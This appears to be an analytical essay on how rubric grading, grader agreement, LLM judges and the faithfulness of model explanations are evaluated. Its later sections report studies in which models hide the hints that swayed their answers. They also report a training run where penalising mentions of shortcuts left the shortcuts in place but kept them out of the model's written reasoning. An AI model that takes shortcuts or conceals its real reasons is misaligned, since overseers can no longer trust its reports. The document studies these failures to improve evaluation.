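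When the output is code, running tests provides a partial check on a high rubric score. In the study by Gerek and colleagues, 17.9% of the fixes that failed the tests scored at least as high as the average fix that passed. Some of the tests were faulty, and some defects are hard to see without running the code. Essays usually have no such test to show that a high score is wrong.

With weighted criteria, an answer can also score well despite a serious fault. An answer that earns 90 of 100 points and loses 10 for dangerous advice still scores 80%. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving no points for a case if the answer contains any safety-critical error on their list, though this works only for the listed errors.

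Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, use 30 equally weighted criteria per case and acknowledge that equal weights ignore how severe an error is. They also worry that an average rewards answers that meet scattered criteria but miss crucial ones. Their alternative gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria. Credit then rises from 1/21 for meeting 10 to full credit for meeting all 30.

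This threshold doesn't identify which criteria are crucial, and it can favour uneven work. A model that meets 15 of 30 criteria on each of two patient cases averages 50% and scores 29% under the new measure. A model that meets 25 on the first case and 5 on the second has the same average but scores 38%, even though it did poorly on the second case.

Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold by having physicians answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 of 30. Either the physicians answered poorly, or a good answer doesn't need to meet most of the criteria. The 11 models in the study met 40% to 52%, but an automated grader marked their answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the physicians'.

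Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for answers of different lengths, scores rose by about 6 points for every 1,000 characters. Some of the added text may have been useful, but a rubric that only rewards content gives a writer no reason to leave anything out.

Coherence is difficult to split into separate decisions. Suppose a grader uses a rubric to check whether an essay on compulsory voting states a position, gives evidence about turnout, raises an objection and replies to it. An essay could do all four even if its evidence doesn't support its position and its reply misses the point of the objection. Shuffling the paragraphs might not change the score.

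The examiner could add a criterion such as "the reply answers the objection". But deciding whether it does may be as hard as grading the essay without a rubric. Narrower criteria would be easier to apply, but they would bring back the risk that a weak essay meets them all.

Originality causes a different problem, because nobody can write a criterion for an idea they haven't thought of. A general criterion such as "makes an original point" leaves the judge to decide what counts as original. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no checklists may not capture quality in creative writing. Even in a practical example about drinking water, two answers met every criterion, and the judge chose between them using a standard that wasn't in the rubric.

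### What gains in expert agreement show

Zhang, Li and colleagues offer evidence that good criteria can still greatly improve grading. Their system, RubricsTree, evaluates answers to personal health questions, which may involve data such as a user's sleep or heart rate. Health experts reviewed 4,000 real questions and developed a tree of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. For each new question, a model selects the relevant branches.

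RubricsTree agreed more closely with a separate panel of experts than an earlier system in which a judge scored answers according to general principles. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.291 to 0.876 for whole answers, and kappa rose from 0.431 to 0.787. These large gains show that splitting an evaluation into small decisions does not necessarily make it less like an expert's.

These results do not show that the criteria cover everything that matters. The kappa measures agreement on individual criteria, so it mainly shows that the experts and the judge understood the questions the same way. If the tree had no criterion for coherence, they could agree perfectly about an incoherent answer. Only one of the six health experts on the panel was a physician, and no one tested the system on essays.

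In a second experiment, which tested more than agreement, Zhang, Li and colleagues changed the instructions or data available to the chatbot and checked whether the score of its answer fell. RubricsTree lowered the score in at least 93% of cases when the user's data were wrong or the instructions were inappropriate, but in only 63% to 76% of cases when important instructions were missing. The older system often gave higher scores to the answers produced under worse conditions.

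RubricsTree was therefore better at catching bad information than at detecting missing guidance. The paper also acknowledges that the model that selects the branches may leave out rare criteria that are critical for safety.

A more direct test of the objection would take pairs of texts with equal rubric scores and ask experts who had not seen the rubric to choose the better text in each pair. If the experts consistently agreed, the rubric would be missing something they value.

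## What agreement between graders shows about an essay's quality

Experts can establish which of two texts is better only if they agree, and essay graders have long disagreed. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a study from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), collected grades from 53 readers on 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They had no common standard, because the aim was to find out how much opinions differ when nobody controls the grading.

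The 53 readers used a nine-grade scale and gave 94% of the papers at least seven different grades, and every paper at least five. They disagreed less than this suggests, because a few unusual readers are enough to add extreme grades. As a rough illustration, if grades followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of two grades, and any two readers' grades had a correlation of 0.7, a typical paper would still receive about six different grades.

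The correlation between two readers is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the number of readers, and its median was only 0.31. More than half of the variation in grades was random or came from individual readers' preferences. But there was also a substantial core of agreement about which papers were good, and most of the remaining differences came from five "schools of thought". According to Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, these schools focused on ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor.

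An earlier ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), also found a large core of agreement among 20 readers who graded 38 essays. The readers seemed to form three weak schools of thought, though these groups may have arisen by chance. The five schools found in the 1961 study are more credible because it used almost eight times as many essays.

### Training and common criteria

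Examiners must control grading when the results matter to candidates. Coffman, McConville and Myers (1964), in *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963*, studied an exam in which about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay. Grading took 145 readers a week, with an average of about 550 essays per reader even if each essay was read only once.

A common scale with sample papers for each grade can make readers more consistent, and so can common criteria. Diederich later developed a scale with eight weighted criteria, each marked out of five. Haswell writes that Diederich meant it as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences, although other people used it to pass or fail papers. Critics, including Haswell in earlier work, have accused the 1961 study of reducing good writing to a few factors.

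Shared criteria can make graders agree without changing anyone's opinion of an essay. Suppose two readers both give an essay 9 out of 10 for ideas and 5 for mechanics. If one reader counts ideas twice as heavily and the other counts mechanics twice as heavily, their overall grades are 7.7 and 6.3. If the examiners require equal weights, both readers give 7, but they agree only because the examiners decided how much ideas matter.

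Training graders doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used grades that trained raters had given to short essays by German students. The training included an explanation of the criteria, a trial rating and a discussion of the results. On four economics tasks, Krippendorff's alpha still ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 for coherence, and from 0.04 to 0.54 for the yes-or-no question of whether the student reached a clear conclusion.

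### Giving more weight to large disagreements

Ordinary kappa treats a difference of one grade the same as a difference of five. Research on automated essay scoring, in which software grades essays, therefore often uses quadratic weighted kappa. This version squares each difference between two grades, so a two-grade gap counts four times as much as a one-grade gap:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference / mean squared difference expected by chance)

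Suppose two examiners each give 100 essays a grade from 1 to 3. Both give grade 1 to 25 essays, grade 2 to 50 and grade 3 to 25. If we paired their grades at random, the mean squared difference would be 1. The table compares two possible sets of results.

| | Many small differences | A few large differences |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 60 essays | 90 essays |
| One grade apart | 40 essays | 0 essays |
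| Two grades apart | 0 essays | 10 essays |
| Mean squared difference | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The weighted version gives both pairs of examiners the same score, although in the second case ten essays got the top grade from one examiner and the bottom grade from the other. Reporting only this score therefore hides whether the examiners differ slightly on many essays or completely on a few.

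Baumartz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which four language models graded short answers. The models' agreement with human graders, measured by weighted kappa, was moderate, but their agreement with each other was much higher. If we had seen only the models' grades, we might have trusted them too much.

### Averaging several graders

Examiners can also average several readers' grades. Devon, an English county, did this for its school entrance exam in 1939, using four teachers per essay, according to *Holistic grading*. If k graders are equally precise and each pair has a correlation of r, then:

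reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For four graders with a correlation of 0.5, this gives a reliability of 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Reliability is the share of the variation in their average score that comes from what the graders have in common. It is also the correlation we would expect between the average scores of two such panels.

A reliable average is evidence of quality only if the graders' errors are independent. If half of the variation in each grader's marks is the grader's own random error and the other half reflects quality, the average of four graders' marks has a correlation of 0.89 with quality.

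But suppose only a quarter of the variation reflects quality, and another quarter reflects a shared preference for long essays that is unrelated to quality. Any two graders still have a correlation of 0.5, so the formula still gives 0.8, and we can't distinguish this case from the earlier one using the grades alone. Yet only 40% of the variation in the average now comes from quality, and adding graders could never raise this above 50%.

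With the 1961 readers' median correlation of 0.31, the formula gives a reliability of 0.64 for a panel of four and 0.96 for all 53. A second panel of 53 with the same mix of readers would therefore give the papers almost the same average grades, but a panel with more readers from one school of thought might not. The average is a compromise between the schools, and its high reliability doesn't show that readers from any school would accept it as the right grade.

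### Thirty-two models and three judges

Language models used as judges show a similar contrast between averages and single grades. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had 32 models each complete 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, ranging from fiction to financial reports. Three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every text from 1 to 10 on criteria written for each task. They did this at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

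The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. For individual texts by the same model, the correlation between pairs of judges averaged 0.72. The intraclass correlation was lower, at 0.67, because it also falls when one judge consistently scores higher than another, and Gemini tended to give higher scores than the other two judges.

Averaging explains much of this contrast, which Song and colleagues call a paradox. If a judge is typically off by one point on a single text, and its errors are independent, its average over 100 texts is typically off by only a tenth of a point. The models' average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8, so errors that small would rarely change the ranking. Some of the models hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which made the extremes easy to tell apart. An evaluator can therefore trust these judges to rank very different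 models without trusting their grades for single essays.

Judges also agreed less about the output of better models. Across the 32 models, average score and agreement between judges had a rank correlation of −0.51. The correlation between judges was 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, and near 0.88 for several weak models. Song and colleagues conclude that superficial features are enough to identify bad writing but not to tell good texts apart.

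A simpler explanation is that a good model's texts may all be of similar quality. Suppose the variance due to a judge's errors is always 1. If the variance in real quality is 4, two judges' scores have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8. If the variance in quality is only 1.5, the correlation falls to 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, although the judges are just as precise. This could also explain why the worst model, whose texts were mostly incoherent, had the lowest agreement (0.60). Comparing how far apart two judges' scores for the same text typically are, for good texts and for bad ones, would help to separate the two explanations.

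### The pitch deck

Song and colleagues designed a longer procedure to find out whether judges agree for good reasons. Each judge first writes down what an expert would know about the task, then lists biases that might affect the grade, writes a rubric with five headings, and scores the text on each. The researchers tried this on texts by the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

One text was an investor pitch for an education company in China. Under the ordinary procedure, Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3, praising its confident projections and professional tone. After the knowledge step, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. Claude and GPT-5.1 criticized the pitch for ignoring a 2021 policy that banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and for giving inconsistent financial figures.

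Song and colleagues present the company as a tutoring business that the policy had made illegal, but the comments they quote from Claude and GPT-5.1 describe it as a vocational education company. If that description is right, the pitch failed to explain how the policy affected the company, which is a less serious fault than proposing a banned business.

The judges' comments also seem to conflict about what the pitch contains. Gemini praised it for turning policy constraints into an advantage, while Claude wrote that it completely ignored the policy. A person could settle this by reading the pitch, and could check the financial figures with a calculator. So at least part of this disagreement comes from a judge's mistake rather than a difference in taste.

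### Deeper judgement or a missing common rubric

Across all tasks, the longer procedure reduced the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier agreement was superficial and that the judges were now thinking more deeply. But the procedure also removed the judges' shared rubric. Further tests varied how much of the rubric the judges shared.

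| Rubric | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procedure with a shared rubric | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Each judge writes a separate rubric | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Each judge writes criteria under five shared headings | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude writes the rubric for all the judges | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The correlation between judges averages 0.24 when each writes a separate rubric and 0.62 when they share just five headings: content, style, structure, language and creativity. Song and colleagues say that shared structure accounts for 62% of agreement, which is the increase divided by the higher correlation. The figure comes from texts by two models, so it may not apply to other studies.

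With shared headings, one model's agreement was lower than under the ordinary procedure and the other's was slightly higher. So most of the drop seems to come from losing the shared headings rather than from adding knowledge. Two judges can grade a horror story differently if one scores its "Psychological Ambiguity" and the other its plot, even if they would agree about both.

Song and colleagues argue that noise alone would reduce agreement in every subject, whereas agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, where professional standards are clearer, and fell by 0.06 in literature. But each subject had only 12 to 19 tasks, so a correlation could easily change by 0.15 by chance, and the drop in literature is no evidence of a real effect. Oddly, agreement over all subjects fell by 0.18, more than in any single subject reported. This is mathematically possible, but it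 makes the pattern harder to interpret.

Gemini's high scores may have contributed to the drop. Under the longer procedure, Gemini averaged 9.0 out of 10, while the other judges each averaged about 7. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish good texts from better ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation between Claude and GPT-5.1 also fell, from 0.68 to 0.52 at the lowest temperature. Random sampling is also an unlikely cause, since the correlation fell even at that temperature.

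Some examples suggest deeper judgement. All three judges noticed that a financial report contained invented figures and scored it between 4.5 and 4.7. They used their knowledge to reach the same conclusion for the same reason, so deeper judgement can occur with close agreement as well as with disagreement.

The study has no human grades, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which procedure is more accurate. A better test would add known errors to some texts, keep the headings the same, and check whether the knowledge step makes judges lower the right scores. Running the procedure twice with the same judge would show how much of the variation is noise.

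### Why a judge can seem to beat human graders

Studies with human grades often pool them into one label, such as the median, and measure how closely a judge agrees with it. On texts that divide the human graders, judges can then appear to do better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways this can happen even if the judge is no better than a person.

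Their examples are short texts about software. In one set, six people rated 400 commit messages, which are notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. For half of the messages, ratings of how well the message explained the reason for the change differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. For these contested messages, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63, while the human raters' alpha with one another was 0.40.

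That comparison is unfair because averaging the human grades cancels some of their errors. Suppose any two graders' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and their errors are independent. Another grader of the same ability would then have a correlation of 0.65 with the average of six such graders. A judge with that correlation would look better than the human graders despite being only as good as they are.

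A fairer baseline leaves out one human rater at a time and compares that person's grades with the median of the other five. This raised the human figure from 0.40 to 0.57. GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant. Comparing GPT-4 directly with individual raters still gave it a small but significant lead of 0.07.

The second problem arises when an evaluator chooses texts because the human graders disagreed about them. Suppose the evaluator selects only essays that one grader passed and another failed. The two graders agree on none of these essays, however skilled the graders are. Coin flips would match each grader's marks about half the time, so by this measure they would seem more reliable than either grader.

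He and colleagues found this effect in summaries of computer code. Where three raters all gave different grades for content, GPT-4 Turbo beat even the fairer baseline by 0.43 on both programming languages tested. They then treated one rater as the judge and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human judge beat the baseline by 0.48 on one language and 0.39 on the other, while GPT-4 Turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

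Across all texts, contested or not, the human baseline was higher than the best judge from the original studies in all nine comparisons, though not always significantly. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than those judges, though even stronger models have appeared since.

For evaluators who need a single score, He and colleagues propose one that is 0 for random grading and 1 for a judge as close to the human graders as they are to one another. It gives more weight to texts on which the humans agree. In their worked example, three people rate three texts:

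| Human grades | Average gap between two humans | Average gap between a random grade and a human | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 |

The weight is the random gap minus the human gap, or zero if that would be negative. If a judge gives 4 to each of the first two texts, its average gaps from the human grades are 1 and 0.33. The score divides the judge's weighted improvement over random grading by the humans':

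(2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60

The judge's grade for the third text has no effect on the result. This is sensible if the graders disagreed because they made mistakes. But if they disagreed because the text is good in one way and bad in another, the score leaves out the kind of text for which the choice of judge may matter most.

### Replacing one of the graders

Baumartz and colleagues treat each human grade as equally plausible instead of pooling the grades into one label. They replace one human rater with a model and check whether agreement within the group falls. Their data are 631 answers by economics and medical students, graded by two to five raters. All their models can run on a university's own computers.

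With the best combination of model and prompt, agreement stayed the same or rose on 91 of 103 criteria. Models also passed a second test on 90 criteria. This test compares how well the model and each human rater match the rest of the group, with some allowance for the model being cheaper.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts the best of about 50 combinations for each task. If replacing a human with a given combination were equally likely to raise or lower agreement, at least one of five independent combinations would raise it 97% of the time. The 50 combinations are not independent, since many use the same model, but choosing the best one still favours the models. Retesting each task's best combination on new answers would show how much of the advantage remains.

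A model can also pass more easily when the raters disagree with each other. On one task, their alpha for whether the answer reached a clear conclusion was 0.04, so replacing one of them could hardly make agreement worse. Most of the criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular diagnosis. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a model would grade a long essay overall. Baumartz and colleagues acknowledge that they measure agreement with the group, not whether the grades are valid.

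### Whether an essay has one correct grade

Treating every human grade as equally plausible makes sense if an essay can deserve more than one grade, which researchers call rating indeterminacy. Guerdan and colleagues, cited by Baumartz and colleagues, study judges without assuming that there is always a single correct rating, and they allow for one person to consider several ratings correct.

Requiring a single grade can make graders seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose two examiners both think an essay deserves either a 3 or a 4, but the form allows only one grade. If each picks at random, their grades will differ half the time, although they have the same opinion of the essay.

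Graders may also have different but reasonable standards, as the five schools of thought suggest. Averaging their grades would hide this difference, and adding more graders wouldn't show which standard is right.

The opposing view is that most disagreement is error. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two people comparing children's creative writing agree about which piece is better about 85% of the time, and that their company's AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. They found that most of the big disagreements between people and the AI came from a person pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

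The company sells this AI marking, so it has an interest in blaming the human graders. Looking at the biggest disagreements also makes accidents seem more common than they are. A grader who presses the wrong button can make a terrible essay beat an excellent one, whereas differences in taste mostly affect essays of similar quality. So Christodoulou and Wheadon may be right about the disagreements they reviewed but have missed many smaller ones with a different cause.

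Evaluators could measure how much disagreement is random by having the same people grade the same essays again after they have forgotten their first grades. If different graders' grades have a correlation of 0.5, and each grader's first and second grades have a correlation of 0.8, then about 50% of the variation is common to all graders, 30% comes from stable personal standards and 20% is random. If the second correlation were also 0.5, all the disagreement would be random. The 1961 finding that more than half of the variation was random or personal does not separate the two.

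A grader's stable standard can still be a mistake, such as rewarding neat handwriting. To check, an evaluator could type out the essays, or point out a factual error, without revealing anyone else's grade. If the grades then move closer together, at least some of the disagreement was error. If they stay apart after everyone has the same facts, the graders probably value different things. Asking graders to mark every grade they would accept, not just one, would show whether the grades they find acceptable overlap.

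These tests need each person's separate grades. He and colleagues recommend that researchers publish them, because a pooled label hides how the graders differed. The grades must also show who gave them. Each code summary comes with three ratings from a group of nine people, but the raters aren't identified, so nobody can tell whether the same person was consistently strict or just careless on a few summaries.

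## How to evaluate explanations

Suppose a bank's AI model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. Graders may all agree that this explanation is clear and sensible, even if the model rejected the application because of the applicant's address. They couldn't discover the real reason by reading the explanation more carefully.

An explanation can be good in at least four ways, and it can succeed in one while failing in another.

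| Property | Example that has it | What the example lacks | How to check the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth about the subject | A correct university-level proof, shown to a ten-year-old | Usefulness to that learner | Compare the claims with what experts or reliable sources know |
| Plausibility to a reader | "Summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the sun" | Truth, since the northern summer comes when the Earth is farthest away | Ask readers whether they find it convincing |
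| Usefulness to a learner | "Electric current flows through a wire like water through a pipe" | Literal truth | Test learners on new problems |
| Faithfulness to what produced the answer | A list of the billions of numbers inside a model that determine its answers | Plausibility and usefulness, since nobody can follow it | Change the input and see how the model's answers change |

A reader can judge only an explanation's plausibility from its text alone. A contradiction proves that part of the explanation is false, but otherwise the reader needs outside knowledge to judge whether it is true. To measure usefulness without an answer key for the explanations, an evaluator could give two groups of students different explanations and compare their results on new problems with known answers.

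An explanation can be true and plausible without being faithful. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) describes asking GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. The model said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But it said no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

A false explanation can still be faithful. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, and then answers that penguins can fly too, it is at least applying the rule it stated.

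### Predicting the model's other answers

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a test called counterfactual simulatability, which evaluates explanations written in ordinary language. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and uses them to predict how the model will answer changed versions of the question. The evaluator then gives the model those versions and checks the predictions against its answers. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct.

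Suppose the loan model rejects an applicant who earns $35,000, and its explanation is that the only reason is an income below $40,000. The evaluator writes ten variations of the application.

| Change to the application | Number | Reader's prediction | Model's answers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the income above $40,000 | 5 | Approve | 2 approved, 3 rejected | 2 |
| Keep the income and change other details | 5 | Reject | 1 approved, 4 rejected | 4 |

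Six of the ten predictions hold, so precision is 60%. Each prediction is a label with one right answer, the model's decision. The evaluator can therefore score the explanation without an answer key showing whether the bank should have made the loan.

Ten variations give only a rough estimate, though. If they are a random sample of possible variations, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

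Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. Precision averaged about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written afterwards. As a check, the researchers also made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect clearly unfaithful explanations.

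People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Among explanations for the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.02. Each explanation's precision was calculated from at most ten predictions, so random error would weaken the correlation, but it is unlikely to hide a strong one. A grader who picks the most convincing explanation is therefore probably not picking the most faithful one.

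### Whether the explanation helps at all

In the loan example, a precision of 60% is lower than a reader could achieve without the explanation. The model rejected seven of the ten variations, so a reader who always predicted "reject" would have been right 70% of the time.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have readers predict each answer both with and without the explanation. They measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides:

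gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the loan model, this is (0.6 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = −0.33, so the explanation made the predictions worse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design with people and language models as readers.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the tasks were yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The two cases in a pair usually came from real data and differed in at most two details. Five models acted as readers, and every tested model's explanations improved the readers' predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction.

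In one of the misleading cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

A positive gain doesn't prove that an explanation describes what produced the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues also gave readers explanations from a model in a different family that had reached the same answer. These produced about nine tenths of the gain that the models' own explanations did. The remaining tenth is evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack, but most of the benefit could come from any sensible account of how such cases are usually decided.

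Random variation also limits the gain, because nobody can reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For one Qwen model, perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have produced a gain of 78%, while its explanations produced 36%. Randomness therefore explains about a third of the gap between 36% and 100%.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) runs every version of a prompt 30 times to account for randomness. In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a short program that picks a random number, and it misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one run. Other names that suggested a range also caused the error, while neutral names prevented it.

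Another AI model, which ran the experiments, came up with the explanation that the names had misled Gemma. A model's own account may therefore not be the best explanation of its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model three tools for reading the target model's internal activity, but none improved the strong model's predictions of which changes would matter.

### Explanations of open-ended outputs

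The loan test works because the model can only approve or reject. Even if a model explains how it summarises news articles, no reader can predict the exact words of its next summary.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) splits an explanation into parts and turns each part into a yes-or-no prediction. For example, if a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that the model's summary of an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony.

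They tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, and had people check the predictions. Precision was 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. When they included the explanation in the prompt for the new output, precision rose to 100%, so the test can detect when a model follows its explanation.

The difference between the tasks is harder to interpret. Almost any summary mentions the key event, so readers might have made many of the same predictions without an explanation. Medical advice can reasonably vary because several suggestions may suit the same patient. An evaluator could measure this variation by asking the model the original medical question twice and checking how often it repeats its suggestions.

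### Planting a hint

In another black-box test, the evaluator gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The evaluator first asks a multiple-choice question normally, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct answer, because the hint can point to any option the model didn't choose the first time.

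*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models answered 498 questions, and the text hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. Young used two automated methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three judges.

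| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
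| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint has the highest rate by phrase search and the second lowest by Claude's judgment. This is probably because the phrase search accepts any mention of the professor's view, whereas Young asked Claude whether the reasoning relied on the hint. For example, the phrase search would count a response in which the model writes that a professor favours B, writes that it will work out the answer independently, and then chooses B. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels, so we can't tell which is more accurate.

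The rate at which models acknowledged hints also varied widely, from 39.7% to 89.9% by Claude's count, and a model's size did not predict it well. The rate depended even more on which text Young examined. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a person who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning and none of the answers.

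Reading both texts still isn't enough. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a related analysis of 10,506 cases, in which neither text mentioned the hint 11.8% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They sampled many explanations for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, this rate rose to about 90% with 16 samples. It rose little for other kinds of hint.

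That 90% is less reassuring for someone who reads only one explanation. If each explanation had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, about 90% of sets of 16 would include at least one that did. Learning that an explanation was merely incomplete also doesn't help a rejected applicant if the factor it left out was their address.

Mayne and colleagues worry that hint tests stop working as models learn to ignore hints. The models Young tested still followed hints 20% to 45% of the time on average, so the test remained informative for them. But passing it may reveal little about a model's explanations on ordinary questions, where nobody has planted an obvious cause. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points in hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions.

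### Rewording the question

An evaluator can also reword a question without changing its meaning and compare the explanations. If the loan model rejects the same application both times, but the explanation cites income the first time and address the second, at least one explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

If a model explains the same decision differently when the prompt is reworded, at least one explanation is probably unfaithful. This isn't certain, because the rewording may have changed what the model relied on. Karvonen and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt can alter an output for no apparent reason, such as changing a story's main character from Sarah to Anna. Matching explanations don't prove faithfulness either, since a model could give the same false reason every time. If the explanations cite an applicant's income, a more informative test is to raise that income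 under both wordings and see whether the decision changes.

### Penalising what the reasoning admits

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's account of a training run that accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task. The run was small, and Google did not use it in any model it released.

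*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase applies to their number. It would have taken 126 at the end. The shortcuts it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was behaving better.

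In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The result is a reason not to grade explanations by how they read, especially if the grades affect training. A bank that rewarded its model for respectable-sounding explanations could teach it to cite income instead of addresses without changing its decisions. The danger is smaller if the evaluator never uses the grades to train or choose a model. Even then, an explanation that reveals a bad reason for a decision may be more faithful than one that sounds fair, so the evaluator shouldn't mark it down for revealing that reason.

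### Vague, unreadable and untested explanations

A model can avoid wrong predictions by giving vague explanations. "The decision reflects the applicant's overall profile" doesn't imply an answer for any of the ten variations. Chen and colleagues leave out variations with no implied answer when they calculate precision, so a vague explanation could score 100% from one lucky prediction.

They therefore also measure generality, which is higher when an explanation supports predictions about a wider variety of inputs. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork". But more general explanations were not more precise, so an evaluator needs both measures. The gain used by Mayne and colleagues handles vagueness more simply, because every variation stays in the test and an explanation that doesn't help with any of them should score about 0.

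An explanation may also be faithful but too hard for its intended reader. A language model might make excellent predictions from 40 pages of conditions that no loan applicant would finish. If the explanation is for applicants, they should make at least some of the predictions. But readers may disagree about what an explanation implies, so a wrong prediction can be the reader's fault. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people's agreement had a kappa of 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions and only 0.27 on a task about which of two replies people would prefer.

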